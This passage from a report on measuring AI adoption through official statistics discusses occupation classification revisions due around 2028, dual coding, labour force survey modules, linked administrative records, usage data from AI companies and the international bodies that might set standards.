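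Dual coding could also supply the missing weights for converting between countries' occupation systems. Ten countries could each contribute 2,000 job descriptions for coders to classify in both the US SOC and ISCO-08. At two minutes per description, this would take one coder about 670 hours, or roughly four months. The sample would average only 46 people for each detailed ISCO group, so the weights would be too rough to be useful except for large occupations. Countries could join only if their statistical offices had kept people's own descriptions of their jobs and were allowed to let coders read them.

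### The revisions due around 2028

Statistical offices will need dual coding soon, because several classifications are changing at about the same time.

| Classification | Timetable | AI in the published plans |
|---|---|---|
| ISCO | Work on the revision continues through 2027; presentation to the International Conference of Labour Statisticians in 2028 | Not mentioned |
| US SOC | Final structure in 2027; agencies use it from 2028 | No AI occupation named, but the public could propose new occupations |
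| ISCED, UNESCO's classification of education | Adoption planned for 2027 | A review panel recommended adding emerging fields such as AI |

The American revision may be running late. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists a first public notice in June 2024 and a plan for the responsible committee to send its initial recommendations by the end of 2025, but it gives no date for publishing them. The first notice included specific questions about care workers and emergency telecommunicators. Australia and the UK are revising their systems separately, and Australia's new version is due in 2027.

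New occupation codes can capture new jobs better than changes within existing ones. If the revisions add a code for AI engineers, statisticians will be able to count them. But an accountant who starts drafting reports with AI remains in the same occupation, and a separate code for accountants who use AI would become pointless once most of them did. *Official Statistics in the AI Era* (2026), a conference paper, proposes changing ISCO-08 to capture both new occupations and tasks that generative AI has altered. Survey questions on AI use are probably better for the altered tasks, because statisticians can revise them without disrupting the classification.

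The US committee intends to keep the current major groups, so the breaks should be smaller in broad totals than in detailed ones. O\*NET is built on the US SOC, so researchers who use its tasks will have to match them to the new codes. Countries will also switch at different times, so after 2028 a researcher may be comparing US data in new codes with European data still in ISCO-08.

The official crosswalk between the next ISCO and the US SOC may take years to appear. The ILO's resolution on ISCO-08 dates from 2007, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics approved its crosswalk from ISCO-08 to the SOC in 2012. At the same pace, the next crosswalk would not be ready before about 2032. Agencies could shorten the gap by coding at least one survey year in both the old and new versions and publishing the results.

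### Task surveys and detailed codes

Regular task surveys would show how much the work done in the same occupation differs between countries, but the OECD's and the World Bank's surveys cover few poor countries.

National offices could add a short module to an existing labour force survey. Lewandowski and colleagues needed only 18 questions to adjust their exposure scores. At ten seconds each, these would take three minutes per respondent, or 250 hours for 5,000 respondents. Interviewers would already be in contact with respondents, and the sample would include the rural workers whom the World Bank's survey leaves out. Job tasks usually change slowly, so a module every few years would probably be enough unless AI speeds up the change.

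Such a module would be most useful alongside four-digit occupation codes, which separate differences in tasks from differences in the mix of jobs. Many surveys record occupations only at one or two digits. A survey of 20,000 workers has an average of 46 in each four-digit group, too few to publish results for most of them, but the office can still combine these groups into two-digit averages. If a two-digit group contains 500 sampled workers and their exposure scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, the group's average has a margin of error of about 0.013, much smaller than the errors of 0.08 or more that borrowed weights can cause within a group.

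Payroll and tax records could give far larger samples than surveys. For the US, Goldschlag suggests adding occupation to the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which the Census Bureau compiles from millions of unemployment insurance records. The Bureau could take occupations from tax returns, as researchers have begun to do, or states could collect them from employers, as Washington state does. The indicators come out after about nine months, which is slower than a monthly survey, but they would be detailed enough to show what is happening to young programmers.

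People often describe their jobs on tax returns in a word or two, which makes detailed coding difficult. Employers know their staff's jobs better, but reporting them takes time, and two employers may choose different codes for the same work. Coordinating the states' systems would also be hard, as Goldschlag acknowledges.

### Access to individual records

Secure access to microdata would let researchers compare individual firms instead of whole industries, as the OECD's shared programs already do. In the US, approved researchers work in Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, and Goldschlag wants more money for studies of AI there.

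He also proposes linking the Census Bureau's surveys on AI use to its records of who works where. The Bureau could then show whether firms that use AI hire or lose more workers than other firms. Once the records include occupations, it could also show which kinds of workers those firms hire or lose. This link would give researchers evidence from firms that use AI, so they would not have to assume that exposed workers are affected.

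Linking surveys to other records requires a reliable business register, in which each firm has a single identifier. In March 2026, the UN Statistical Commission, where national statistical offices agree on common standards, welcomed a global assessment of such registers and stressed that some countries need help building them (*Report on the fifty-seventh session*, 2026). Firms would have no new forms to fill in. Most of the cost would fall on the statistical offices, whose staff have to approve projects, link the records and check that the results reveal no individual firm.

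### Usage totals from AI companies

An agreement with AI companies could set common rules for their usage figures, which each company now defines for itself. At a minimum, the rules would need to cover:

- what counts as an active user, and over what period
- how the company assigns users to countries
- whether business accounts and phone apps are included
- how small a group can be before the company withholds its figure
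- how long the company must publish old and new series together when its method changes

Companies' user totals can't be added together, even if each is accurate. If two companies each report that 20% of a country's adults use their chatbots, the combined rate could be anywhere from 20% to 40%, depending on how many people use both. A household survey that asks people which tools they use would show the overlap. Models that people run on their own computers may send the developer no usage data, so surveys will remain the only source for some AI use.

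Goldschlag suggests that AI companies could also give statistical agencies confidential lists of their business customers. The agencies would match these to their own records, as they already do with firms that hold patents, to find each customer's industry and size. They would publish only totals. New, Meyjes and Carson, whom Goldschlag cites, proposed reporting AI use by industry, but AI companies rarely know which industry a customer's workplace belongs to.

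Such matching would also correct for one company's customers being atypical. Ramp, a firm that manages business expenses, found that 48% of its customers paid for AI in February 2026. The Census Bureau estimated from its survey that 18% of all US firms used AI that month.

There is little sign yet of binding agreements. According to *Update on ITU statistics work* (Magpantay, 2025), a draft statement for the UN General Assembly's 2025 review of digital development called on companies to make data available. This call does not oblige them to, and Goldschlag warns that a company can stop publishing whenever doing so no longer benefits it. Companies may also fear that detailed figures would help their competitors. Sending the data confidentially to a statistical agency would reduce this risk, though companies may be unwilling to give customer lists to a foreign government.

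### Who decides

| Body | Main responsibility | State of agreement in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Statistical Commission | Endorses international classifications and standards | No decision on how to measure AI use at its 2026 session |
| ILO | ISCO | Revised version due in 2028 |
| OECD | Skills survey and shared programs for firm records | Its 2019 definition of AI is not a statistical standard |
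| Eurostat | Firm and household surveys in Europe | Common questions, with legal force in the EU |
| ITU | Household indicators on digital technology | Five priority topics on AI agreed, but not their wording |
| G20 | Political support for common measures | Four questions posed in 2021 |

None of these bodies is responsible for the whole system. The ITU's AI proposals cover households, while UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, collects countries' figures on how businesses use digital technology. The OECD has experience with firm surveys but represents mostly rich countries. It is therefore not obvious which body should be responsible for a worldwide question on firms' use of AI.

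In March 2026, the UN Statistical Commission supported a new group, hosted by Rwanda's statistical office, on making official data ready for use with AI. The group is due to report in February 2027. A group on measuring AI use would need a separate decision. On that subject, the Commission only took note of a report from the Partnership on Measuring ICT for Development, through which 14 international and regional agencies coordinate digital statistics.

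The Partnership may offer the best route to a global standard. It maintains a list of more than 50 core indicators on digital technology that the Commission has endorsed. When its members compared the list with UN goals, they found that AI was among the areas without indicators. A General Assembly resolution has since given the Partnership a mandate to assess the list, according to ITU's *Measuring What Matters* (2026). The review is due to reach the Commission in 2027. If AI use is added to the list, countries will have an agreed indicator to collect, but no obligation to do so.

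ITU's expert groups may first have to settle their own terms of reference. Saudi Arabia and a regional group of communications authorities filed comments or proposals on those terms at the end of September 2026, and Egypt filed its decision on the proposed changes the same day, according to the document list for ITU's *2026 Annual Meetings of the Expert Groups on Telecommunication/ICT Indicators* (2026).

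### Arguments against standardising

International agreement on survey questions is slow and AI changes quickly, so the questions go out of date. According to Attwenger's timetable, Eurostat takes about two years to add a new question, which is why its 2023 household survey did not cover ChatGPT. A global standard would probably take longer.

Offices can deal with this by keeping a small core of questions fixed and changing the rest to suit current needs, as Goldschlag recommends for the US. The core could cover whether people used AI, how often and for what, while the list of example products changes each year. Even if a question's wording stays the same, however, its meaning shifts as people's idea of AI changes. ITU's *Measuring AI uptake in the EU surveys on ICT usage* (2025), a slide presentation, lists the growing number of products that include AI, or claim to, as a difficulty. Once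 nearly everyone uses such products, a yes-or-no question will provide little information, and hours of use will matter more.

Survey questions can be comparable across countries without identical wording. People in different countries use different AI products, so each country can name its own popular ones, such as WhatsApp's assistant in Brazil, provided that tests show people understand the question in the same way. *Measuring AI through Household Surveys* (Paredes Viera, 2025) lists such tests as future work, along with asking policymakers which figures they need. Countries that need different figures can also add their own questions after the shared ones, though there is limited room because questionnaires are already long.

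The same problem is harder for occupation systems, because a country may want groups that fit its own labour market. It can keep those groups if it also gives each person an ISCO code. Converting individual records is more accurate than converting published totals, because the coder can use the job description.

**Old series lose value.** An office that adopts a shared question breaks the series its government relies on. Overlaps and dual coding reduce this loss but can't eliminate it. In late 2025, the new American wording produced a rate about 1.7 times the old one. Applying that ratio to September 2023, when 3.7% of firms used AI under the old wording, gives 6.3%. The true figure could be quite different, because firms may have adopted AI for marketing and office work later than for production. An office that values its long series can keep asking a small part of its sample the old question.

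**Poor countries lack basic data.** The UN Statistical Commission noted in 2026 that some countries lack money and staff and have not yet adopted even the 2008 version of the national accounts standard. In these countries, an AI survey could displace more urgent statistical work. In Africa, a technical group on classifications held its first meeting only in April 2025.

This is a good argument against separate AI surveys in these countries, but not against most of the system's components. A labour force survey with four-digit occupation codes is useful for wage, education and migration policy whether or not anyone uses AI. The statistical office can then add a few AI questions to the same survey. Where about 3% of adults use AI, a simple random sample of 5,000 gives a margin of error of about half a percentage point, which is precise enough for a first estimate. The office could repeat the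 questions every two or three years until use becomes common, though it would still need outside money to pay for interviews in person.

Models and company data are cheaper than surveys, and no survey programme covers nearly as much as Microsoft's quarterly figures or Garg and colleagues' task labels. A government that wants to know about AI use this year also can't wait for the next revision of ISCO. For broad comparisons between rich and poor countries, cheap estimates may already be good enough.

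Nobody can tell how wrong model-based estimates are without other data to check them against. Only surveys revealed how doubtful Microsoft's figures for China and the US are. A model's errors are also likely to be largest in the countries with the fewest surveys. Asking the same survey questions in a dozen low- and middle-income countries would show how large the errors are and let researchers correct estimates for similar countries.

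A statistical office can use surveys to measure how many people use AI, and company data to estimate changes between surveys. Suppose a survey finds that 30% of adults used AI in spring, and an index based on company data rises from 20 to 25 by autumn. Raising the survey result by the same 25% gives an autumn estimate of 37.5%. If the next survey finds only 33%, the index has overstated growth, perhaps because one company gained users from another, and the office can revise its estimates for the months in between.
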